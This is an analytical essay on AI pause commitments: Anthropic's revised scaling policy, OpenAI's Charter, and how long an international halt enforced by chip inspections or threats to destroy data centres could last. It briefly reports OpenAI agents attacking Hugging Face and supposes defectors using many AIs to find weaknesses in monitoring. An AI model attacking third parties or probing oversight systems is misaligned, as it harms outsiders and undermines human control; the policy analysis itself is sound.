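The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, in place before continuing. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above mostly blank, hoping that governments would be helping by the time those levels were needed.

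The promise did change what the company did. To meet the third level, Anthropic built classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons, and switched them on in May 2025. But that same month it narrowed the security standard for that level, so that it no longer had to protect its model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers at this level didn't depend on such people. That may be right, but it is awkward for a company to relax a requirement in the month it takes effect.

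The next levels were much harder to meet. They were generally understood to require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves, and the RAND report that Anthropic relied on described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible". Holden Karnofsky, the early defender of tool AI, had since joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026), he reports that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He could see no way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

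On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with a list of things it would do regardless of what its rivals did, and a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the higher requirements by itself.

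Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and he thinks companies should admit it. He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, since the opposite conclusion would have forced Anthropic to stop. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but such pressure is a problem for any promise to stop at a threshold, because the people who decide whether a model has crossed it are usually the ones who would have to stop.

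People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky points out that the policy always allowed for revision, including if other developers weren't keeping similar commitments. He had helped METR develop the general idea in 2023, and METR's original description allowed a company to carry on if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, provided it admitted openly that its own work was no longer safe. But one commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay recalls that Anthropic employees had told him in almost every conversation that the policy was an explicit commitment, and that he should hold the company to it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay about trust in the company, says Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

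*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That seems a fair judgement of the decision itself. But whether Anthropic broke its promise or properly revised it makes little difference to a rival or government that had been counting on the company to stop.

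### The "Anthropic in the lead" clause

What remains of the promise is in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the current version in early December, covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
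| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

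The first of these is the "Anthropic in the lead" clause. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which can happen in two ways. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to go twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate. Doubling is a demanding standard because it means two years of progress in one. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective, a year at double speed makes it 81 times more effective.

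The strong argument that Anthropic must then require has to show that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, that no employee, including the chief executive, could either, and that the model is unlikely to cause one on its own.

Suppose Anthropic is about to build such a model, its nearest competitor is eight months behind, and the safety work will take two years. Under the clause, Anthropic would delay for perhaps six months. By then it might no longer consider its lead significant, and it could go ahead without the argument. Like any promise that uses up a lead, this one can't delay development for longer than the lead lasts. Anthropic also doesn't define "significant" or "soon", and the clause applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence about its competitors, so it is free to continue if it is unsure how close they are.

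Together, the commitments oblige Anthropic to delay when no competitor is close, or when all the close ones are careful. If a close competitor is careless, which is the case most people who worry about a race have in mind, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

The first half of the clause may already apply. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with a document from the day before, which said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Both can be true, since the earlier judgement was about a single model and the later one was about the company's pace. The second half of the clause almost certainly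 doesn't apply. OpenAI and Google are a few weeks away at most, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model. The clause therefore requires nothing of Anthropic at present.

The threshold has been hard to define. In February Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) compared progress with the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic has since revised the definition twice, and the new baseline, the fastest pace ever sustained without much help from AI, is probably harder to double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, although most researchers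 involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed.

These events support Karnofsky in one respect. He felt pressure to deny that the threshold had been crossed when crossing it would have meant stopping. Once that was no longer the consequence, Anthropic announced, based on a forecast, that it had met the threshold, though it could easily have put off the announcement. But this candour came with much weaker consequences for meeting the threshold. Anthropic plans to log and monitor all its critical AI development, attempt ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment more systematically and publish reports that outsiders will review. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, the same finding would have required a pause or slowdown.

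### Would a lone pause let the least careful set the pace?

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The company's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) similarly argues that a pause by one developer mainly changes who is in front.

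The argument is mostly right for a company with a three-week lead, because stopping alone gains little more than those three weeks, and the company then gradually loses its influence over what the others do. The argument is weaker for a leader that is a year ahead, and the clause in the appendix more or less amounts to a concession of this point.

Critics answer that the argument leaves out how a pause can affect other people's decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of a deal is serious. If China refused and seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Because the pause is meant to help start a negotiation, it can be worthwhile even if it can't last. But the plan suits the United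 States better than it suits a single company, which can't offer China anything on behalf of its competitors.

Another answer is that a company that stays in the race also speeds it up. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that this works best when the company is in the lead and that being in the lead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers that a bad trade if even the best practices are far from good enough, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place.

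Karnofsky's strongest objection to one company pausing alone was about timing. He expected a long "grey zone" in which a company could no longer show that its models were safe but couldn't show that they were dangerous either. People would see a pause during that period as a false alarm. He allowed that stopping to raise the alarm might one day be the best option, depending on the evidence and the politics. Both have changed since he wrote that in February. After the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter, it is much harder to believe that everyone would ignore a leading company that stopped and explained why. The pause might still fail to persuade the companies just behind, and Karnofsky thought some of them would treat it as an opportunity.

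### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter covers the case where another project is in the lead. If a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

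The two companies' promises would complement each other, because Anthropic's lapses when a competitor catches up and OpenAI's would keep OpenAI from catching up. If Anthropic were ahead and both promises held, it could delay development for safety work, with OpenAI's help, until a third developer caught up.

In practice, the Charter clause gives OpenAI at least as much room to decide as Anthropic has. OpenAI judges whether the other project is careful, whether it shares OpenAI's values and how close it is to building AGI. When several companies are level, OpenAI can also say that none of them is getting there first. OpenAI has plainly not stopped competing with Anthropic, and the clause has had no visible effect on its conduct.

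### What leaders said and did in 2026

In 2026 the leading companies called for a slowdown far more openly than before, but mostly asked for one that would bind everyone. In June Anthropic called for a coordinated pause. In July the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government for the means to slow AI later, but did not ask any company to stop. In September Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI warned against scaling at full speed for much longer, but gave no date for slowing down. OpenAI released stronger models that month and again in November.

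Two companies also chose to hold something back. One was OpenAI, which paused some of its model training in July after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By OpenAI's own account the pause covered only some training, although Sam Altman's remark about it could suggest that all training stopped. The company released GPT-6 Astra within about two months of the disclosure. This shows that a leading company will interrupt some of its work after a serious accident, and make a real sacrifice to do so. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would stop before an accident.

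Anthropic's delay is the better test, because Amodei says that no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company was putting off its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) gives the most precise account. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also refers to the release.

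Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Using a model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research and development continues during the six weeks. Its staff can keep improving methods with help from its existing models.

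A second measure is a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Amodei proposes a legal period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try out a 14-day version on itself. Lifland estimates that 14 days, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The longer period would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that limiting the use of new models in research gains more time than postponing a single training run.

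Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, Nolan reports. So the company has voluntarily given something up. But Amodei describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He gives no test for when it should believe that, and a company whose whole strategy assumes AI can be built safely will find the conclusion hard to reach.

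### The American refusal to pause

If a state is the leader, the best evidence about whether it would stop is what its government says while it is ahead. Treasury Secretary Bessent argues that America can't pause because China won't. That is a fair objection to America stopping alone for years, but not to the employees' letter, in which they asked for the means to slow down together with other countries. It also doesn't rule out a short pause, since a country three to seven months ahead could stop for one month and still be ahead if its rival kept to its present pace. Mowshowitz credits Amodei with a similar reply, that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

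Bessent's position also makes stopping less attractive to companies, because a company that stops alone can't expect this government to make its competitors stop too. It gives companies an excuse as well, since each can say it would gladly slow down if the government arranged it, without having to follow through as long as the government refuses.

### Investors, staff and self-interest

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after raising $81 billion. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei announced the delay, and closed 15.9% higher, although critics might expect the new shareholders to punish any delay. The rise doesn't show that investors like pauses, because some may have been buying on rumours from the preceding weekend, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, that it had found a way to use AI to break encryption. The delay also set progress back by only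 two or three days, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to one that cost a year of sales.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. This would help them defend a decision to stop, but it doesn't oblige them to make one.

Pressure from staff and former allies mostly favours stopping. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it listed, demanding a ban on AI that improves itself, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Amodei's proposals seem partly meant to answer these critics. But resignations can weaken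 a promise to stop, because the people who leave are the ones most likely to have insisted on keeping it.

Fear of China is probably the hardest of these pressures to remove, because Amodei shares it. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and no safety result at Anthropic could ensure that. As long as he holds this view, a close Chinese competitor will be a reason to continue, however badly the alignment research is going.

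Some people suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect themselves from competition, and chatbot subscribers have sued four of them over an alleged agreement. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that froze everyone at today's level would keep today's leaders ahead, and new rules usually cost small companies more. Amodei also wants to keep export controls, which hold back foreign competitors.

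Self-interest doesn't explain other parts of Amodei's proposal well. A waiting period for significantly more capable models would mainly burden the companies that build them. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and doesn't want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would ask for the reverse. A company could also favor the same policy out of self-interest or real concern, so the charge of self-interest doesn't show that the policy is wrong. But it is a good reason to look at what a company gives up before others have to.

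### What would make a promise credible

To be credible, a promise to stop would first have to take the decision away from the people who want to continue. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the main argument for going ahead is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Outsiders can advise, but they can't tell the public everything they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That worry is legitimate, and a government agency with the power to see everything and order a delay would avoid this problem.

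Withdrawing the promise would also have to take a long time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and may publish a new one on the day it takes effect. If it had to give a year's notice before weakening a commitment, the commitment would at least cover the next few generations of models.

A company could also offer now to stop if named competitors stop too, and say how each could verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic comes close to this in its appendix, but it promises to match competitors' safety measures, not to join them in a halt. The company would lose nothing by making the offer if its competitors refused, and they could no longer use the excuse that nobody had asked them.

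What a company stops matters as much as how long it stops. A company gives up little by postponing one training run if its research continues, but keeping new models out of AI research means giving up what competitors most want. Anthropic could show it is serious by extending its 14 days to the 60 or 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone.

Anthropic faces a smaller test in January. It has said that it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If it publishes its standard before deciding, outsiders will be able to see whether it kept to it. Otherwise, an announcement that it is satisfied won't show them whether it would ever have waited longer.

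## How long a halt could hold

Anthropic can extend its delay in January, but it can't stop OpenAI or Google from going ahead in the meantime. A leader that wants more time than its own lead gives needs other developers to stop too. How long they stay stopped depends on what stopped them:

| What stops development | What ends it | Roughly how long it might last |
|---|---|---|
| One developer stops alone | A rival catches up | Weeks for an American company, three to seven months if the whole country stops |
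| Denial holds rivals back | They make or find substitutes | A few years |
| Someone destroys the rivals' equipment | They rebuild | Months to a few years |
| Rivals agree to stop and accept inspections | One of them cheats, or a government changes its mind | Two years to several decades |

The durations for denial, force and agreement are rough guesses based on the history of nuclear weapons. Only force or agreement could in principle stop everyone, and agreement seems more likely to last.

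A halt may have to last a long time. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes one that continues until researchers have "justified confidence" that they can resume safely, and nobody knows when that will be. In the meantime, a country could secretly build dangerous AI while others kept to the agreement, or openly withdraw from it.

### A covert project with 1.5% of the chips

Suppose that all countries agree to stop, but one of them hides 1.5% of the world's AI chips for a covert project. The project can't get more chips, but it can improve its methods. To match what the world's whole stock could do on the day the halt began, it must get about 67 times as much out of each chip. If better methods triple what each chip can do every year, this takes log 67 ÷ log 3, or about 3.8 years. If they add only 50% a year, it takes about 10.4 years.

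This is an illustration and not a forecast. Much depends on how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous AI, which nobody knows. No developer has all the world's chips, so a fraction of the stock might be enough, or the whole stock might be too little:

| Computing power that a dangerous AI requires | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the stock | 1.7 years | 4.7 years |
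| The whole stock | 3.8 years | 10.4 years |
| Ten times the stock | 5.9 years | 16 years |

Chips also wear out. If the project loses 15% of them each year and can't replace them, the two figures for the whole stock rise to about 4.5 and 17 years. Wear therefore adds little time if methods improve fast, but a lot if they improve slowly.

### How fast methods improve without more chips

The faster rate is close to the usual estimates. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a different method, putting many tests on one scale, and its estimates were somewhat higher but broadly consistent.

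The slower rate assumes that a small project would share only part of this progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models to measure each one's effect, and these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding improvements that other researchers had measured brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over the older design grows with computing power.

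A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, and a 100-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year. So a covert project too small to benefit from large-scale improvements might progress at roughly the slower rate.

But a covert project could be large by today's standards. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the leading machines had more than 100,000 chips in 2025. In *AI 2040*'s story of Chinese cheating, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, only 0.25% of the world's stock by 2029. A project that size could use many methods that work only at today's largest scale.

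Methods may also be improving faster than they were. METR's calculation from Anthropic's private figures in 2026 suggested that overall progress there had almost doubled in speed. If methods alone improved at twice the usual pace, they would make each chip nine times as useful every year, and the covert project would make up its factor of 67 in under two years. It would probably take longer than that, because Anthropic had far more chips for experiments than a covert project would, and some of the best AI in the world to help with its research.

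### Why *AI 2040* expects more than a decade

The 1.5% comes from *AI 2040*, which estimates that the United States and China could find the other 98.5%. According to Astral Codex Ten, most AI chips are in data centres the size of small cities, each of which uses as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the best chips.

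A supplement to the plan, quoted in the discussion under *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the Americans finding unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries are competent. The range is an 80% interval, so 1.5% would be a bad outcome for the inspectors, but the hidden share could be higher.

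*AI 2040* estimates that a project with these chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. This is much longer than 3.8 years, mainly because research also takes chips. In the same post, the best guess of Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, is that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to go through an intelligence explosion, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

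In another comment, the plan's authors estimate that the covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power a leading company had before the deal. If Larsen's ratio also holds for larger cuts, the project would need about 14 years to do what would have taken that company one year. Larsen's interval gives a range of about 6 to 22 years.

The estimate also assumes that the covert project gets little help from legal AI. This means the project can't steal the weights of the best models or learn much by distilling them, and can't use legal AIs for its own research without the monitors noticing.

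New methods are harder to keep from the covert project, because Plan A makes research public. The plan limits this leak by relying on larger training runs, which a project with few chips can't copy. If regulators failed to slow the search for better methods, the covert project would get those methods without having to develop them, and its position would be closer to the one in the simple illustration. A decade-long halt is therefore plausible if the rest of the plan works, but I would not expect it to last that long if regulators failed to control research.

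The project would also have to stay hidden all that time. If inspectors, spies and whistleblowers had a 20% chance each year of exposing it, it would have a 43% chance of staying secret for 3.8 years, but only about a 10% chance of staying secret for 10.4. Slower progress therefore makes exposure more likely. *AI 2040* estimates a roughly 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

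Large programmes can stay secret for years, though. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had no solid evidence of its size until one of its leading scientists defected in 1989. The convention had no inspections, which is a good reason to insist on them for AI.

### What smuggling suggests about the missing chips

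Chip smuggling offers a rough check on whether investigators could find 98.5% of the stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power. If China has 15% of the world's total, as it did in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* sample, smuggled chips make up about 5% of the world's stock, more than three times the 1.5% that *AI 2040* expects to go missing.

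Investigators have documented only part of this trade. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy only about 450 H100s. Public records of data centres also have gaps. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset covers just 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

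None of these investigators could enter a Chinese data centre or demand Nvidia's full sales records. Under an agreement, inspectors could do both, so they could account for smuggled chips in declared data centres. A government that prepares to cheat before it signs is a more serious problem, because it could use existing smuggling networks.

Even so, the length of a halt depends much less on errors in the chip count than on how fast methods improve, and inspectors can't count methods as they can chips. If a covert project had 5% of the stock instead of 1.5%, the illustration's 3.8 years would fall to 2.7, and its 10.4 years to 7.4.

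A perfect count of chips wouldn't protect a halt forever either. Astral Codex Ten warns that countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a safe deal once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored. *AI 2040* puts the world's total at about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 16 chips could do what all of those can do after about 15 years. At 1.5 times a year, it would take about 40. The true times are probably longer, since many improvements don't work at such a small scale, but these estimates suggest that a halt without limits on research can last decades at most.

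### Why a later breakdown could be worse

*AI 2040* treats an open breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than a covert project. It puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades by 2040 at about 50%, compared with about 10% for an undetected project. Over ten years, a 50% chance works out to a risk of roughly 7% a year. If that annual risk stayed the same, the deal would have about a one-in-eight chance of lasting thirty years.

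Tom Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that under Plan A, a breakdown of the halt would be more dangerous the later it came. The plan holds back software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow. By Davidson's reading, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the limits on software then failed, developers could use all of it to build dangerous AI.

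He uses the plan's estimate that an intelligence explosion goes about five times faster with ten times more computing power. A hundredfold increase by 2033 would make it 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it about 600 times faster. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Larsen's interval for the speedup from each tenfold increase is 3.5 to 8, which gives a range of 12 to 64 times faster in 2033 and 150 to about 4,100 times faster in 2040.

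Regulators would forbid some published methods as too dangerous, so unused methods would accumulate during a halt. A government that left the deal could start using all of them at once. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to try them.

If one project could reach superintelligence within a week, its rivals might not find out in time to respond, which gives each party to a halt a reason to leave first. A government that merely suspects another of preparing to do this may go first, even if it would rather that nobody did. In the stag hunt, the more a country fears being left behind, the more it must trust its rival before it can safely hold back.

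However, a faster intelligence explosion is also more dangerous to whoever starts it. A government that believes it would lose control of its AI within hours has little to gain from being first. The temptation to go first is greatest for a government that fears its rivals and is confident in its own engineers.

The effect of the extra speed also depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the new data centres could raise that risk a lot. Years of alignment research during the deal would lower it, so if the research went well, a breakdown in 2040 might be safer than a race in 2030, even though AI would advance faster.

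### Threatening to destroy a defector's data centres

Plan A proposes enforcing a halt with a threat that the United States and China both accept as part of the deal. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Under the plan, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If China catches the United States breaking the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the data centres, and the United States can do the same to China.

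Davidson doubts that anyone would detect a violation fast enough. Inspectors who need three days to detect a violation would leave time to act if an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, but not if it takes 15 hours. A defector could also copy its weights and new algorithms to another site just before losing its data centres, and so start the next race with a lead. It might have millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Davidson suggests training AIs everywhere to refuse such work.

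He also doubts that the other side could destroy the data centres quickly. A defector could prepare to fly in troops to defend them, disrupt the attacker's forces, and secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips. Keeping each country's military well away from its own data centres would help. The arrangement becomes harder to maintain once a third party catches up. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and some within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy the ones within China's reach, and China and Europe could cheat together.

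Davidson mainly doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. The same fear could undermine Plan A, because China might not destroy American data centres if it expected to lose its own. If the United States cheated, China would have to either race with its computing power intact or attack and have both countries lose most of theirs. Attacking might not even help China win, since it would be left with a smaller share of the world's chips than before.

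A defector with working chip factories and billions of robots could soon replace destroyed data centres, so the other side would have to destroy the factories and robots too. Davidson thinks this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls, which cost it far less than such destruction would. Presidents also change and public support fades. In a fast intelligence explosion, even a few days of hesitation could be too long.

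One remedy he mentions is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy. It would also put AI in charge of weapons under an agreement that exists because people can't yet trust AI.

The threat should work best in the deal's early years, when an intelligence explosion would still take weeks and the countries would lose less by carrying out the threat. By 2040 it would have to work within hours, and the countries would lose far more. So it supports a pause of a few years much better than one lasting decades while computing power grows.

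### Fewer chips or fewer new methods

Davidson's alternative, a freeze on new chips with slow progress in software, would leave less computing power available for rapid AI progress if the halt ended. He also argues that it is easier to reverse. If the software route turned out to be unsafe, the countries could switch to building more data centres, whereas a country that had already built them would be very reluctant to tear them down.

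The freeze's main weakness is that a covert project could use leaked software, which is much harder to contain than data centres. Davidson suggests better security, methods that work only with huge amounts of computing power, and designing legal chips and software together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. If these measures failed, the freeze would slow an open breakdown of the halt but help a hidden project advance faster.

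Some readers of *AI 2040* would go further and dismantle the supply chain, including chip factories and the machines that print the finest circuits. One guessed that if such a deal collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AI again, and could use that time to revive the agreement. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would be worth much more if the rest had been destroyed.

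### How long nuclear monopolies, attacks and treaties lasted

Governments have tried denial, force and agreement against nuclear weapons, with very different results:

| Case | Time gained | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | Four years | The Soviet Union built its own bomb |
| Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Disputed | Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment |
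| Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 | Almost none to about two years | Iran replaced the centrifuges |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Months to two years, by early estimates | Iran kept its expertise |
| START and New START, 1994–2026 | About 30 years | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015–2018 | Under three years | The United States withdrew |

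The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than the Americans expected. In 1948 their intelligence agencies thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviets tested one almost four years earlier, partly because spies had supplied the design. A country that relies on denying rivals a technology can easily overestimate how long it has, and AI weights are easier to copy than a bomb.

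Attacks on nuclear programmes have a mixed record of delaying them. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that Iraq's Osirak reactor was poorly suited to making a bomb, and that the attack on it pushed Iraq into a larger and more secret weapons programme. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 ended that programme, so the attack may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by years or not at all. American officials privately thought that the Stuxnet cyberattack had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept growing. After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, a leaked American intelligence assessment estimated a delay of a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years.

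Attacks could delay AI development for longer if they hit the few factories that make the best chips. A country could recover faster from attacks on its data centres alone, and it would have a new reason to hide its next project.

The treaties between the United States and Russia lasted longest. START was in force from December 1994 to December 2009, and New START from February 2011 to February 2026. Both limited numbers of weapons, which inspectors could count, and left each country with enough to destroy the other. Neither government had to trust that the other had stopped research. The two countries suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, though the treaty stayed in force for nearly six more years.

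Kroenig and Marine write in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (2026) that New START's expiry left the world without enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. They blame both the rivalry between the United States and Russia and the rise of China as a third nuclear power, which may have 1,500 warheads by 2035. An AI agreement between two countries could fail the same way if a third caught up, and better methods would make catching up easier every year.

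Good verification can show that nobody is cheating on a deal, but it can't make a government want to stay in it. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits in its 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left in May 2018 under a new president. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. An AI deal signed in 2029 would have to survive the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036 to last until 2040.

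### What would settle the estimates

Larsen says the *AI 2040* team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain. Most of the uncertainty in his sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. He also wants to know how much that progress would slow if researchers couldn't run large experiments.

An AI company could test this by giving two equally good research teams the same goal for a year, but giving one team ten times as many chips. If the team with fewer chips made almost as much progress, the illustration's 3.8 years would be a better estimate than a decade. The company should also test each team's improvements at several scales to see which ones a covert project could use.

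A government could test the chip count on its own territory before negotiating with anyone. One team would hide a few thousand chips, and another would look for them using sales records, electricity data and interviews. The test wouldn't reproduce a hostile state's efforts to hide chips, but if the searchers missed a tenth of the chips in a friendly country, nobody should rely on the 98.5% figure. Similar exercises could show whether outsiders can steal model weights, or how much they can learn by distillation.

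The chance that a government will withdraw is harder to measure. Larsen recommends a more serious study of how often past agreements declined and how a deal over AI would differ from them. There are few close precedents, and the range from the Iran deal to START is already a factor of ten. Negotiators could learn more from the terms that rivals will accept, especially whether each government will agree to a long notice period before leaving and to inspections until the day it leaves.

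## What a delay must achieve to be worth its cost

Even if a halt could last for decades, it might not be worth keeping up for that long, because a successful delay also postpones the benefits of superintelligence. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, and might help prevent nuclear wars and engineered pandemics. About 170,000 people die every day, so with each year of delay, about 60 million more people die before it arrives, and the world spends another year exposed to those other dangers.

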